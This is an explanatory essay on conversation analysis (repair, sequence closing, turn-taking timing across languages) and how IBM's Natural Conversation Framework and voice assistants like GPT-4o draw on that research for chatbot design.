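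An open form leaves the speaker to guess what went wrong. In an extract from Schegloff and colleagues, one speaker suggests coming over to talk, and the other says, "'Talk', you mean get drunk don't you." The first says "What?" Instead of repeating the remark, the other says "It's Saturday", as if the trouble lay in the justification for it. Intonation can narrow the guess. Kendrick found that "what" with a rising pitch works as an open form, while "what" with a falling pitch shows that the listener cannot tell what a word such as "that" or "it" refers to. For example, James asks, "Have you heard of that one?", Kerry says "What." with a falling pitch, and James explains that it is like a documentary about Bono. A typed "what" has no pitch, so a chatbot would have to rely on punctuation and the preceding turn. "What do you mean?" is less ambiguous because it shows that the trouble is one of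 understanding, though not where in the turn it lies.

The question words are more exact. At a family meal, a speaker reports that Phillips got very drunk at a reception. The mother asks "Who?", and the speaker says "Phillips". She then asks "Who's Phillips", and the speaker says that he is Pam Bensen's husband. The speaker takes "Who?" to mean that she did not hear the name, and "Who's Phillips" to mean that she heard it but does not know the man.

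A listener who has caught most of a turn can repeat part of it and put a question word in place of what they missed. When Sue complains about all the "semis" (articulated lorries) going by at night, Bob says "All the what?", and she needs to say only "Semis." In Kendrick's account, the question word "which" shows that the listener has found more than one thing the speaker might mean, and "what" shows that they have not identified any. When Kate asks Fabrice if he can see the wall, he says "Which wall." She says "That wall" and points.

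A partial repeat without a question word is harder to interpret. Liz, searching for the name of a small farm vehicle, mentions "little Kubota things". Charlotte says "Kubota?", and Liz replies, "Yeah, it's a brand." Liz confirms that Charlotte heard correctly and explains the word in case she did not know it. She needs to do both because, as Dingemanse and Enfield note, a repeat can either ask for confirmation of the repeated words or show that they need explaining. It can also prompt a correction. A student claims to be home by "one ten". When someone repeats "One ten?", the student says, "Two o'clock. My class ends one ten."

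With a candidate understanding, the listener proposes what the speaker meant, and the speaker only has to confirm or correct it. Travis says that some of the things "they've done" are pretty rotten. Kevin asks "Who.", waits 0.4 seconds, and then offers "in France?", which Travis confirms with "Yeah." When Jessica says that she had a chocolate biscuit in her bag, Matthew says "A single one", and she corrects him with "I have some." Candidate understandings were the most common form in Kendrick's collection, with 64 of the 227 cases, against 42 for the open forms. Schegloff and colleagues had described candidate understandings as beginning with "you mean", but only two of the 64 had those words.

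Schegloff and colleagues also ranked the forms by strength, or how well they locate the trouble, and observed that listeners drop a weaker form in favour of a stronger one. One listener, told that a visitor is staying until Monday, begins a repeat with "Til-" but switches to "oh you mean like a week from tomorrow." If one repair fails, the next is usually stronger. Told that someone's cousin teaches "there", another listener asks "Where.", then "Columbia?", then "You mean Manhattan?", before it emerges that the two speakers have different Columbias in mind.

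Dingemanse and Enfield doubt that this ranking alone can explain every choice. "Huh?" and "Sorry?" are equally poor at locating the trouble, but a speaker who says "Sorry?" also takes some responsibility for it. A speaker may choose a form for that reason, or to show how much they already know.

People also use these forms when they have heard and understood. Kelly says that they have "a week" left, and Heather asks, "A week till what." Kelly says until they finish, but then adds "isn't it" and changes the figure to ten days. Heather replies, "No, wait. We're week six." Kelly had apparently taken the question as a sign of disagreement before Heather confirmed it. Kendrick started with 278 possible cases and kept those in which the other person treated the turn as a genuine repair, by repeating, confirming or correcting something. This excluded a case in which Liz says that she might have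 dressed better for the camera, Charlotte replies, "What. like a ball gown," and Liz just laughs.

### Closing a sequence

After a question is answered, the person who asked it usually has a turn to show what they make of the answer. Analysts call this third position. A sequence closer is a short turn in this position that treats the matter as finished.

Marrese (2023), in *Sequence-closing third (SCT)*, explains how the common closers differ. People use "oh" to register information. Nancy asks whether a man has his own apartment, hears that he does, and says "Oh". After a second of silence, she starts a new sequence by asking how the other speaker got his number. People use "okay" to accept what the other person has done, whether that was agreeing or refusing. When Ali offers to bring something and Bet says "No no nothing", Ali says "Okay." An assessment also expresses an attitude. When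 Nancy learns that the other speaker got the number by calling information, she says "Oh" and then "Very clever." The user who typed "Got it" in the Wittgenstein exchange was in the same position as Nancy, and also claimed to have learned what they asked about.

Small words such as "oh" and "okay" are enough to close a sequence only when little has happened since the answer. Schegloff explains why in *Sequence-closing sequences*, a chapter of his textbook. Talk before a request leads up to the request, and talk between the request and its answer leads up to the answer, so the parties can tell roughly how far they have got. After the answer, nothing in particular is still to come. Once people have talked there for some time, there is no longer an obvious place to say "oh" or "okay" so that the other person will recognise it as closing the whole sequence.

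Speakers have to work out an ending together. Schegloff (2009), in *A Practice for (Re-)Exiting a Sequence*, examines a telephone call in which Annie, who has apparently just found out that she is pregnant, tells her friend Charlene how her father took the news. Annie says early on that he "didn't say too much about it". She soon repeats this, which is a recognisable way of ending a story, but Charlene says only "Mm hm", as if expecting more. Annie continues, tries "So uhm", waits 1.3 seconds, and says again that he didn't say too much, but still gets no response. When she adds "which was good", Charlene asks, "Went okay then?" Annie agrees, Charlene says "Well that's good", and Annie asks how Charlene is doing. Schegloff thinks Charlene had been waiting to learn how Annie felt about the conversation with her father before taking a view of it herself.

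In another call, Arthur describes his part-time work at a television studio to Rebecca. He sums up with "it's just kinda interesting" and gets a second of silence. He adds that he can certainly learn from it, then that it's not a bad place to be, but she says very little. He breaks off in the middle of the next sentence and announces, "I got hummingbirds now?" Rebecca says "What?", and they discuss bird feeders until he can ask, "Anyway, so how are you doing". Schegloff calls the hummingbirds an escape. He presents only four extracts, chosen to illustrate a particular use of "uh" and "um", so they cannot show how often people get stuck in this way. They do show that a speaker can make several recognisable attempts to end a sequence without succeeding.

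### Why a conversation cannot simply stop

A telephone call does not end just because the speakers have run out of things to tell each other. Whenever a turn might be complete, the rules of turn-taking make it relevant for someone to speak next, so the rules alone could generate turns forever. Schegloff and Sacks call this the closing problem. The participants have to together reach a point where one of them finishes speaking, nobody needs to speak next, and nobody hears the quiet that follows as a silence belonging to one of them.

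Simply going silent does not solve the problem of how to close a conversation, because the other person still expects a turn and will look for a reason why it has not come, such as anger. Schegloff and Sacks distinguish this problem from the everyday difficulty of getting away from a talkative acquaintance. The closing problem arises even when both people are happy to finish, and people routinely solve it without thinking.

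Speakers end a conversation partly through a terminal exchange, an adjacency pair such as "Bye bye" and "Bye". After the second part, neither speaker is obliged to take another turn. People can also close with "see you", "thank you" or "okay". However, the terminal exchange does not settle when somebody may say the first goodbye. A goodbye without warning calls for an immediate goodbye in return, even if the other person was waiting to bring something up.

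The first subject in a conversation tends to look like the reason for having it, so a speaker who does not want to give a piece of news that much weight may wait until it fits something another person has said. Nearly an hour into one recording, Ken returns to the subject of street racing, and Roger mentions for the first time that he was in a bad accident the night before, "speaking of racing on the streets". If Ken had chosen another subject, Roger might have found no place for it. A speaker who waits also risks the other person learning the news elsewhere. In another extract, a speaker who has had to find out about a friend's plans some other way complains, "you never tell me anything."

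### Offering to close

People give notice before they close a conversation. One of them says "Well", "Okay" or "So" with a falling pitch and nothing after it, a turn that Schegloff and Sacks call a possible pre-closing. The speaker has taken a turn without adding to the last topic or starting another, and so has in effect passed. The other person can then raise anything without seeming to change the subject. If the other person also passes, both have shown that they have nothing more to bring up, and the two passes begin the closing.

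A pre-closing is called "possible" because it offers to close the conversation but also invites more talk. The first one in a two-party conversation with an 85-page transcript comes on page 20. Words such as "okay" also have other uses, so participants have to recognise a pre-closing by its position. It normally comes after they have finished a topic, for example by agreeing on arrangements or on some proverbial wisdom. "Okay" directly after a question would not work as a pre-closing, because the question would still need an answer.

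A turn's position in a conversation can even outweigh its grammar in determining what the turn does. Jack telephones Judy with an invitation, but she is going out to dinner. He tells her to get her clothes on and go and "collect some of that free food", and says they will get together another time. She says "Okay then Jack", and they exchange goodbyes. Jack's turn has the form of a command, but Schegloff and Sacks point out that Judy has agreed to end the call, and would not be going back on her word if she didn't get dressed.

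Other pre-closings give a reason for stopping, often one that concerns the other person. A caller may say "I don't wanna tie up your phone", and the person who answered may say "This is costing you a lot of money." The reason can also come from something said earlier in the call. Someone who learns at the start that the other person is watching the television series *Daktari* can later offer to let them get back to it. People can say "I gotta go" without this kind of preparation, and can use it to interrupt a topic. It does not invite the other person to add anything, although they still may.

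### One closing, turn by turn

Schegloff and Sacks print the end of a call between two women, Dorrinne and Theresa. Dorrinne finishes a point about something that is "just like bringin the blood up". Theresa replies that things always work out for the best. Such a proverb fits almost any topic and is hard to dispute, so Theresa's reply is a way to end this one. Dorrinne says "Oh certainly", and her agreement closes the topic.

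Dorrinne goes straight on to the possible pre-closing, "Alright Tess." It adds nothing to the topic and raises no other, so Theresa is free to mention anything she has been keeping back. Theresa says "Uh huh" and then "Okay". By raising nothing new, she accepts Dorrinne's offer to close, and the closing is under way.

Dorrinne says "G'bye," the first part of the terminal exchange, to propose that the conversation end with the next turn. Theresa replies "Goodnight," which shows that she has understood the proposal and agrees. Neither woman is now expected to speak, so if the line goes quiet, neither will be heard as failing to reply, and they can hang up.

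Dorrinne could not have closed the conversation by herself. If Theresa had answered "Alright Tess" with news, the conversation would have continued, and Dorrinne would have had to find another place to offer a closing. The proverb also needed agreement before it could end the topic. If Dorrinne had said goodbye without leaving room for a reply, she would have seemed angry.

Either party can reopen a conversation until it ends, though they usually mark what they say as out of place. A caller to a broadcaster named Crandall says "Okay, thank you", Crandall replies "Okay dear", and the caller then says "Oh by the way" before praising the new programmes. In another case, a visitor and a local friend are settling the details of a meeting, and the visitor insists that the friend not prepare any food. After a pause the visitor says "I did wanna tell you", and then that there is something terrible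 to tell: Ada, a woman they both know, has died. The stress on "did" marks the news as something the visitor had meant to say earlier and had held back.

A goodbye may not end the conversation. In one call, a speaker says "Bye bye", and a second later the other says "Hello?" The first speaker is still on the line, but the other has nothing in particular to say and explains that "for a second" they "didn't feel like hanging up."

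Some calls have one purpose from the outset, and the parties normally move to close once they have dealt with it. Schegloff and Sacks suggest that if the person who received such a call offers to close and the caller does not go along, the caller may not be satisfied with the outcome. Anyone who answers enquiries can therefore check for dissatisfaction by offering to close and leaving the caller room to decline.

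Schegloff and Sacks acknowledge limits to their analysis. They worked largely from telephone calls, where hanging up ends both the conversation and the occasion, and they had not studied how people in the same room use posture or movement towards the door to end a conversation. The closing problem also does not arise in the same way in a shared living room or office, where talk can lapse. A chat window that stays open all day is more like the office than the telephone. A user who has what they came for can leave without a word, and their silence need not mean that they are annoyed.

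## How far the patterns hold across languages

Most of the talk examined so far was in English, and much of it came from American telephone calls. A designer who applies its patterns to users in other countries needs to know whether people there talk the same way. Anthropologists had reported that they do not, and that cultures differ greatly in how long people wait before replying. Since 2009, three overlapping teams with ties to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics in the Netherlands have checked such reports against video recordings of everyday talk in a wide range of languages.

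### How soon an answer comes

Stivers, Enfield and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, measured the time between the end of a question and the start of the response in ten languages, some spoken in small indigenous communities and others major world languages. According to Dingemanse and Enfield (2014), in *Let's Talk*, each member of that team took 350 questions and responses from their own recordings. A response that started before the question ended had a negative time.

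*Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, which reviews the results, gives an average gap of 208 milliseconds between question and answer across the ten languages. Japanese speakers were the fastest, at 7 milliseconds, and Danish speakers the slowest, at 469. The Japanese average is so close to zero that many answers must have overlapped the end of the question. All ten languages were within about 250 milliseconds of the overall average, and people sometimes misquote that 250 as the average gap.

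In every language, people confirmed faster than they disconfirmed, and they responded faster when they nodded or shook their head, or when the questioner was looking at them. Stivers and colleagues suggest that people are so sensitive to tempo that a small difference feels fundamental, which would explain the anthropologists' reports.

To answer this fast, speakers must start preparing while the other person is still talking, because even a single word takes at least 600 milliseconds to prepare, according to *The intersection of turn-taking and repair*. They must therefore predict where the turn will end. Dingemanse and Enfield describe a 2006 experiment on how listeners do this. Listeners had no trouble predicting the end of recorded turns played in a robotic monotone, but did very badly when they heard the natural rise and fall of the voice without being able to make out the words.

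*Expanded transition spaces*, a study of the Australian language Garrwa, cites an average of 0.75 seconds between question and answer, about one and a half times the longest average in the ten-language sample. This figure comes from only 62 questions, and the study warns against comparing the two averages directly because the methods differ. *Human turn-taking development* cites a much shorter average of 59 milliseconds, from a count by Mark Dingemanse and Andreas Liesenfeld across 24 languages.

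Some of the disagreement may arise because some researchers time every change of speaker, while others time only questions and answers. One comparison found no significant difference between the two, but it covered only Dutch. Sign languages do fit the original pattern, since their most common gap is also about 200 milliseconds, according to *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*.

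### How often listeners start a repair

In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (2015), Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues collected about four hours of conversation between family and friends in each of twelve languages, from eight language families. They took ten-minute stretches from as many conversations as they could, so that a few unusual speakers would not distort the results. In 48.5 hours they found 2,053 cases of a listener starting a repair, or one every 1.4 minutes.

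Their coding scheme has three basic forms of repair: open requests such as "Huh?", restricted requests such as "Who?", and restricted offers (candidate understandings) such as "She had a boy?" On average, these three forms accounted for 92 per cent of the cases in a language, and combinations of them accounted for the rest.

The coders also noted the circumstances, such as noise, overlapping talk, and whether the listener was busy with something else. Without these difficulties, Dingemanse and colleagues estimate that a repair had a 39 per cent chance of starting with an open request. Noise raised this to 78 per cent, and overlap or a distracted listener to 76 per cent. If an open request had already failed, the next attempt had only a 17 per cent chance of also being open. Schegloff and colleagues had noticed in English that listeners move to more precise forms, and this count extends the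 finding to all twelve languages.

Listeners prefer more precise forms to "Huh?", even though saying "Huh?" every time would be easiest for them and leave the work to the speaker. Dingemanse and colleagues regard this preference as evidence of cooperation, because it reduces the two people's combined effort. The listener's question and the speaker's solution were together about as long as the turn they repaired. When the researchers paired repairs with randomly chosen turns, the repairs were 1.7 times as long as those turns.

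Even the word "Huh?" seems to be shared across languages. Dingemanse and Enfield found something like it in every language they examined, always a single syllable that sounds like a question. They count it as a word rather than a grunt because children have to learn it.

These figures describe face-to-face conversation. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* found that Reddit users often start repairs but often leave them unfinished. A user may never return to read a request for clarification, which would be hard to miss in person.

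### Pairs and expansions in twelve languages

Kendrick, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Sequence organization*, examined whether each pattern occurs in twelve languages from eleven families, but not how often. Seven of the languages were also in the repair study. Each researcher submitted examples from the language they had recorded, and Kobin Kendrick accepted only the clear ones. A pattern counted as present in a language if it had three clear examples, except for the pre-second expansion, which was so rare that one was enough.

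| Type of expansion | What it does | Languages where found |
|---|---|---|
| Generic pre-expansion | Gets the other person's attention | 12 |
| Specific pre-expansion | Prepares for a particular action, such as a request | 11 (not Cha'palaa) |
| Post-first insert | Repairs trouble with the first pair part | 12 |
| Pre-second insert | Gathers what the respondent needs before answering | 9 (not Argentine Sign Language, Tzeltal or Yélî Dnye) |
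| Minimal post-expansion | Closes the sequence with a short turn | 12 |
| Non-minimal post-expansion | Adds a further pair after the answer | 12 |

Jim's long questioning of Bonnie about her drama class is an example of the rarest type. A gap in the table means only that nobody had yet found a clear case, which is weak evidence that the language lacks the pattern.

Kendrick and colleagues also looked at what happened when no response came, because finding pairs in a language does not show that its speakers treat the second part as due. They found people pursuing missing responses in all twelve languages. In a Taiwanese kitchen, a boy pouring milk on his cereal asks his mother to save the little that remains for him. She says nothing, even when he asks her not to give it to his sister. He then adds "hao bu hao", literally "good not good", which Mandarin speakers use to press for a yes or no,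 and she agrees. Speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico, have an expression that a third person can use to tell someone, often a child, to answer.

Kendrick and colleagues attribute the similarities to problems that arise in any adjacency pair. People cannot grant a request that they did not notice or hear, and they may need to know more before they decide. Other arrangements are possible, such as at a press conference, where the chair may collect several questions before anyone answers the first. Kendrick and colleagues expect the shared system to hold only in informal conversation, so their claim does not obviously cover a customer's exchange with a bank's chatbot.

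### Shared structures with different uses

In Tzeltal, the person who asked a question commonly repeats the answer, and the person who gave it then confirms the repetition. English speakers often use a repeat to start a repair, as Charlotte did with "Kubota?". Tzeltal speakers use it as an ordinary way of accepting an answer, and so do speakers of Yurakaré in Bolivia. A dialogue system built on English patterns might treat the repetition as a sign of trouble and explain its answer again.

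Tzeltal speakers also expand the beginnings of some sequences. Hosts must offer food to a guest they invite into the house, and guests routinely refuse the invitation several times before they come in. An English speaker might take the first refusal as final.

Languages differ in how strongly their speakers prefer "yes" to repeating the question. In *Polar answers*, Enfield, Stivers and colleagues (2019) studied answers to yes/no questions in fourteen languages. In all of them, speakers could answer with a word or sound such as "yes" or "uh-huh", or by repeating some or all of the question. In most of the languages, speakers strongly favoured the first. The exceptions were Tzeltal and ǂAkhoe Haiǀǀom, a language of Namibia.

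Users of Argentine Sign Language cannot begin until the other person is looking, so they often wave, tap or stamp on the floor first. A signer who asks a question may lean forward until the answer comes and then sit back, which closes the sequence without a sign.

Speakers of ǂAkhoe Haiǀǀom can also talk without making any response due. In one recording, three women are doing beadwork outdoors. One of them, Ga, asks a question and gets an answer. She then bends over her work and quietly remarks on the beading without looking at anyone. Nobody replies, and nobody seems to mind. After she adds something about the beads, another woman asks what kind they were. Kendrick and colleagues call Ga's remarks broadcasts, and argue that they let others start a sequence without obliging them to. Lance's comments on his hamburgers were similar, which suggests that English speakers also do something like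 this.

### What coding leaves out

To compare twelve languages, researchers have to sort very different turns into the same few categories. They would code Jim's "What gun." as a restricted request, and that code would not record the refusal Bonnie heard in it.

The three repair formats also group together forms that differ in some ways. "Huh?" and "Sorry?" count as the same format, for example, although *On the division of labor in the maintenance of intersubjectivity*, a study of Vietnamese, lists responsibility for the trouble among the things that distinguish repair forms.

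The categories came from English. Kendrick and colleagues started with Schegloff's six types of expansion, so they were more likely to find those six than a seventh that English lacks. They did notice the Tzeltal repetitions, which shows that the method can find patterns they were not looking for. Dingemanse and colleagues used only categories on which their coders reached a set level of agreement, but they checked agreement on English recordings. The check shows that the coders understood the categories in the same way, but not that a second person would have coded the Siwu or Lao conversations as the first did.

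The three studies also share several researchers and languages, so they are less independent than their separate samples suggest. Still, the speakers were not following anyone's theory when they said "Huh?" or pressed for an answer, and the main similarities are so consistent that shared coding habits are unlikely to explain them.

### How an average became a benchmark

In May 2024 OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that takes in speech and produces it directly. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) says that the model can respond in as little as 232 milliseconds and takes 320 on average. It calls this "similar to human response time" and links those words to the 2009 study. The earlier voice mode passed each request through three separate models and took 2.8 seconds on average with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 with GPT-4.

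Federico Rossano, a co-author of the 2009 study, wrote on LinkedIn that he was honoured by the link, but objected that OpenAI had treated the average gap as "a benchmark to hit" rather than "a signal to interpret", when delays and overlaps both mean something. OpenAI's announcement only compares the two speeds and does not call the human one a target, so Rossano was judging how the company had used the figure. Others have adopted it as a point of reference. The voice company Sesame, for example, introduces *TurnBench*, its test of conversational timing, with the typical gap of about 200 milliseconds, though it adds that listeners predict the end of a turn and do not just react to silence.

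Reducing the assistant's delay from several seconds was worthwhile. Dingemanse and Enfield describe an experiment by Felicia Roberts and Alexander Francis, who recorded someone asking for a favour, such as a ride, and someone else answering "sure", then varied the silence in between. Once the silence reached about half a second, students rated the person answering as less willing, although the answer was the same. A later study with Italian and Japanese speakers also found that longer pauses made people sound less willing. By that standard, an assistant that took 2.8 seconds to answer everything would always have sounded reluctant.

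But the same experiment shows why the average is a poor guide to a single reply. A system could match the 2009 figure by waiting 208 milliseconds before every reply, but it would then refuse as quickly as it agreed. In all ten languages, people take longer to refuse than to agree. In The Atlantic's *How Turn-Taking and Short Gaps in Conversation Are Universal* (2016), Stivers said that a rapid "no" to an invitation to the movies "doesn't feel nice". A longer pause than usual lets her add "or not tonight?" before the other person has to refuse.

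The average also doesn't account for who is speaking. In a talk for software developers (AI Engineer, 2025), Tom Shapland said that Danes take longer to respond than Japanese speakers, and that individuals differ too. He described a dental practice whose voice assistant interrupted a patient explaining what they needed. The patient hung up, and the dentist stopped paying the developer. A faster assistant could have made that call worse, because the patient had not finished.

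The 2009 average summarises some 3,500 responses, whose timing depended on whether the speakers were agreeing, refusing, or working out what to say. A voice assistant's delay may depend more on how busy a server is, but the person waiting can't tell what caused it.

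## The Natural Conversation Framework and its pattern library

IBM's Natural Conversation Framework (NCF) turns concepts from research on conversation, including adjacency pairs, expansions, repair and closings, into patterns that a designer can build into a chatbot. It uses much more of this research than OpenAI, which cited one number from it.

The framework began with Robert J. Moore, a sociologist trained in conversation analysis. In the preface to *Conversational UX Design* (2019), which he wrote with the designer Raphael Arar, Moore recalls joining Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto in 1999 and asking colleagues why they could not build a machine that converses. They told him they lacked the dialogue platform it would take. He moved to IBM's Almaden laboratory in San Jose in 2012, the year after IBM's Watson beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy*. In 2015 IBM developed a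 dialogue platform, Watson Dialog, with an authoring tool that Moore says anyone could use. The framework's first implementation, a web application for looking up films called What's in Theaters, ran on Watson Dialog the same year.

Moore set out the framework in *A natural conversation framework for conversational UX design* (2018), a chapter in a volume he edited with three colleagues. The 2019 book is a guide for practitioners. Moore, An and Ren (2023) presented the framework to researchers in human-computer interaction in *The IBM natural conversation framework*.

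### The problem designers had

Designers decided what the intent systems of the time would say. In TechTarget's *Conversational UX design*, an interview with Moore and Arar, Moore says that designers mostly relied on common sense. Few people can describe how they hold a conversation, but conversation analysts had been publishing such descriptions for fifty years. Moore also found that project teams lacked a shared vocabulary. In TechTarget's *The Wild Wild West of conversational design*, he remembers different teams calling the same part of a conversation a turn, an utterance, an input or a topic.

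In their introduction to *Studies in Conversational UX Design* (2018), the volume that contains Moore's chapter, Moore and Arar illustrate the results with made-up exchanges that imitate chatbots they had seen. In one, a user asks whether Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, covers diabetes screening. The chatbot answers, and the user types "thanks". The chatbot replies that it has no results for this question and explains again how to phrase one. It treats everything the user types as a query, so it cannot take "thanks" as the end of a sequence.

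Another of Moore and Arar's chatbots answers and immediately asks, "Was this answer useful?" They call this "hijacking 3rd position". The chatbot's question takes the place of the user's "okay" or "What do you mean?"

### An expandable pair

The NCF's interaction model is an adjacency pair that either party can expand. Moore compares it to an accordion. He demonstrates it with Alma, a chatbot his team built on Watson Assistant, another IBM platform. The user first asks whether Alma knows about restaurants. Alma says it knows a few places, the user asks "a few what?", and Alma repeats "places". The user then asks for a recommendation. Alma asks what kind of food, the user asks what the choices are, and Alma lists three. The user picks Mexican, and Alma gives the name and corner of a restaurant. The user asks "what do you mean?", gets a fuller description, and says "oh ok, thanks".

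This takes 14 turns, and only two of them are the request and the answer. Moore sorts the others by function: screening (checking that a request is worth making), eliciting a detail, repeating, paraphrasing and closing. Schegloff's pre-expansions, insert expansions and post-expansions cover the same functions. Chatbot platforms directly supported only one of them, the agent's question about a missing detail. They gave designers little help with users who respond with a question of their own.

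This requires the system to keep track of the request during the turns in between, which a chatbot that starts afresh with every turn cannot do. Designers use context variables to store values such as the type of food the user chose. Bonnie could understand "Yeah, you can use it" because her request was still open after eighty lines.

Moore also proposes that, since users can always ask for more, the agent should begin with the shortest answer they are likely to understand. In one example, a chatbot says that Medicare covers a test in full if the doctor takes "assignment". Users who do not know the term can ask what it means, so the agent does not have to define it for everyone. Moore justifies the rule by a preference for minimisation, citing a 1979 paper by Sacks and Schegloff. But that paper is about how speakers refer to other people, so it supports the rule only indirectly. Moore's practical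 argument, that long answers are cumbersome to listen to, may be stronger.

### How the library is divided

The 2018 chapter arranges more than 70 patterns in 15 modules. Five modules cover the purposes of a conversation, such as inquiries and troubleshooting. The other ten cover managing the conversation, including how it opens and how the agent responds to insults. The patterns are not tied to a topic. In the quiz pattern, for example, the agent asks a question, the user answers or gives up, and the agent confirms or corrects. Alma uses this pattern for computer trivia and for jokes, such as "What can you hold without ever touching it?" (a conversation). Moore complains that most assistants give the setup and the punchline in a single turn, which leaves the user nothing to guess.

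By 2019 the library had 100 patterns, and Moore and Arar had regrouped them into three classes.

| Conversational activity | Sequence management | Conversation management |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Inquiry (user) | B1 Repair (agent) | C1 Opening (agent) |
| A2 Open request | B2 Repair (user) | C2 Opening (user) |
| A3 Extended telling | B3 Extended repair | C3 Capabilities |
| A4 Quiz | B4 Sequence closers | C4 Closing |
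| A5 Inquiry (agent) | B5 Sequence abort | C5 Disengaging |

A designer chooses from the first column according to what the chatbot is for. A tutoring program might need the quiz, while a photocopier helpline might need the open request. Moore thinks the patterns for managing a conversation suit almost any chatbot. The library has kept growing, and Moore and colleagues report in NC-Bench that it has over 120 patterns.

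### Stories and instructions

Moore follows conversation analysts in recognising a second type of sequence, storytelling, which does not fit into a pair. The teller delivers a story in parts, and the listener uses words such as "uh huh", which analysts call continuers, to encourage the teller to go on. Charlene's "Mm hm" worked this way when Annie was trying to finish the story about her father.

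The NCF uses the same pattern for instructions. When a user asks how to meditate, Alma says to sit comfortably and breathe slowly, then waits until the user says "ok". Alma says to count each breath up to ten and repeat. The user asks what this means, gets an explanation and says "ok" again. Alma gives the last instruction, and the user says "thanks". If Alma had given all three instructions together, the user would have had to explain which one was unclear. Designers can also have the agent continue after a short pause, so that the user doesn't have to say anything.

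The "ok" in this exchange is a request for more, whereas "ok" after the answer to a question usually closes the sequence. The system therefore has to keep track of whether it has reached the last instruction, as well as recognise the word. Storytelling is also missing from NC-Bench, as Moore and colleagues have left it for future work.

### Six things a user can always say

Users can't see their options in a conversation as they can on a screen, so Moore proposes six actions that should work after anything the agent says. Moore compares most of them to features of graphical software. Asking "What can you do?" is like opening a help menu. "What did you say?" gets a repeat, and "What do you mean?" gets a paraphrase, like the description that appears when hovering over a button. "Okay" or "thanks" closes a sequence, like closing a window. "Never mind" works like the escape key, and "goodbye"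 is like logging out.

In TechTarget's *Tackling the 'ask me anything' challenge of a conversational interface*, Moore criticises chatbots that invite users to ask anything, because most can do only a few things. He would rather teach users the six actions. People already use these when they talk to each other, but search engines and earlier chatbots had not responded to them.

### Measuring sequences

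The 2018 chapter also proposes three measures. The number of sequences is how many base pairs each party starts, and Moore takes the user's total as a sign of engagement. The sequence completion rate is the proportion of base pairs that get a second part. Interactional efficiency compares the fewest possible turns, two for every completed pair, with the number actually taken. As a simple ratio, Alma's restaurant conversation would score 2 out of 14, or about 14 per cent.

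Moore tried the measures on three sets of artificial conversations. In one set, the user asked questions, got answers and never expanded a sequence, and completion was 88 per cent and efficiency 92 per cent. In another, the user still got answers but often asked for repeats and paraphrases or said "thanks", and completion was 83 per cent and efficiency 49 per cent. In the third, the chatbot understood almost nothing, and completion was 14 per cent and efficiency 9 per cent. High completion with moderate efficiency shows that the parties succeeded, but with extra effort. Moore advises designers to check what the extra turns were for, because some tasks, such as buying an airline ticket, involve many details, whereas repeated questions like "What do you mean?" suggest a problem with the agent's wording.

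The efficiency score counts a closer as an expansion, so a satisfied user lowers it by saying "thanks" but not by leaving silently.

A bigger difficulty is that the chatbot labels its own logs. The designer attaches a label to each intent and each response, and the system records those labels during use. If it mistakes a complaint for a question and answers the question, the log shows a completed pair, and the mistake comes to light only if the user objects and the system recognises the objection. Moore acknowledges the gap for turns that match no intent, and suggests estimating how many were new requests and reading samples of them. Yet he also says that if a customer is unhappy after a conversation with high scores, the fault must lie with the company's message. That does not follow if the system misunderstood the customer without detecting it.

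Moore and Arar gave the measures less prominence in the 2019 book. They moved the measures to the last chapter and replaced them with a format for writing content as one of the framework's four components.

### A request for life insurance

Moore and colleagues illustrate the labels with a pattern in NC-Bench. A user says they need life insurance with their children as beneficiaries. The agent asks, "What type of policy?" The user asks, "What are my choices?", and the agent says, "Term or whole life." Term insurance pays out only if the policyholder dies within a set number of years, while whole life insurance has no such limit.

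| Words | Label in the pattern | In CA terms |
|---|---|---|
| "I need to get life insurance…" | Partial request (user) | First pair part of the base pair |
| "What type of policy?" | Detail request (agent) | First pair part of an insert expansion, to find out what the agent needs before it can respond |
| "What are my choices?" | Detail request (user) | First pair part of another insert expansion inside that one, to find out what the user needs before answering |
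| "Term or whole life." | Detail (agent) | Second pair part of the inner insert expansion |

Only the innermost pair is complete at this point. The user still has to say which type of policy they want, and the agent still has to respond to the request. If the user says "Term", the agent can ask for another detail or recommend a policy. If the user asks what "term" means, another pair opens inside the two incomplete ones, which stay incomplete.

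The pattern gives both questions the same label, although the agent asks one so that it can grant a request and the user asks the other so that they can answer a question. The order of the turns makes this difference clear. This pattern is harder to distinguish from its neighbour, in which an agent asks a user planning a trip to South America what they like to do on vacation. The user says, "Can you give an example?", and the agent suggests hiking, museums and nightlife. The library treats the user's question as repair, but not "What are my choices?", though both users get a short list of options. An analyst would want to know whether the user had trouble understanding the agent's question, and one typed line may not show that.

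Both insurance questions are pre-second expansions, which Kendrick and colleagues found to be rare in informal talk. An insurance agent can hardly do without them, so how often a pattern occurs in informal talk is a poor guide to how much a designer needs it.

### What changes when a description becomes a design

The turn-taking rules that Sacks and colleagues described do not specify who the parties are, but NCF patterns must, because the designer writes only the agent's side. The library therefore has separate user and agent patterns for openings, inquiries and repairs. Each pattern describes what the user is likely to say and what the agent should say.

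The two parties also differ in what they can understand. In one of Moore's examples, a user types "show me flights", and Alma replies, "What do you mean?" The user adds the two airports, but Alma still does not understand. A person who asks "What do you mean?" has usually heard a request and needs part of it explained. Alma asked because it had not been built to recognise the words. It could only make small talk, tell jokes and deal with computer trivia, so no rephrasing would have helped. Moore uses the example to show why users should first ask what an agent can do, but Alma's question also misled the user about what was wrong. In a note to their 2023 article, Moore, An and Ren accept that the technology of the time could not detect the full range of trouble sources that the major types of repair require.

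An analyst can use Bonnie's next turn to see how she took "What gun.", but a dialogue system has to choose a fixed label before it can reply. Fixed labels are useful because software can act on them and other designers can reuse them.

Moore intends the patterns to work in both text and speech, so his transcripts show who says what but omit the overlaps, pitch and timed silences that analysts record. He recommends plain transcripts because clients and developers can read and change them before anyone builds the agent. But these patterns specify what the agent should do next and not how soon, so they don't distinguish an instant refusal from one that follows a pause. Some practices, such as repeating a message on request, are also much less useful in text, where the user can look back at the last message. Moore still wants text chatbots to do this, since they "appear dumb" if they cannot.

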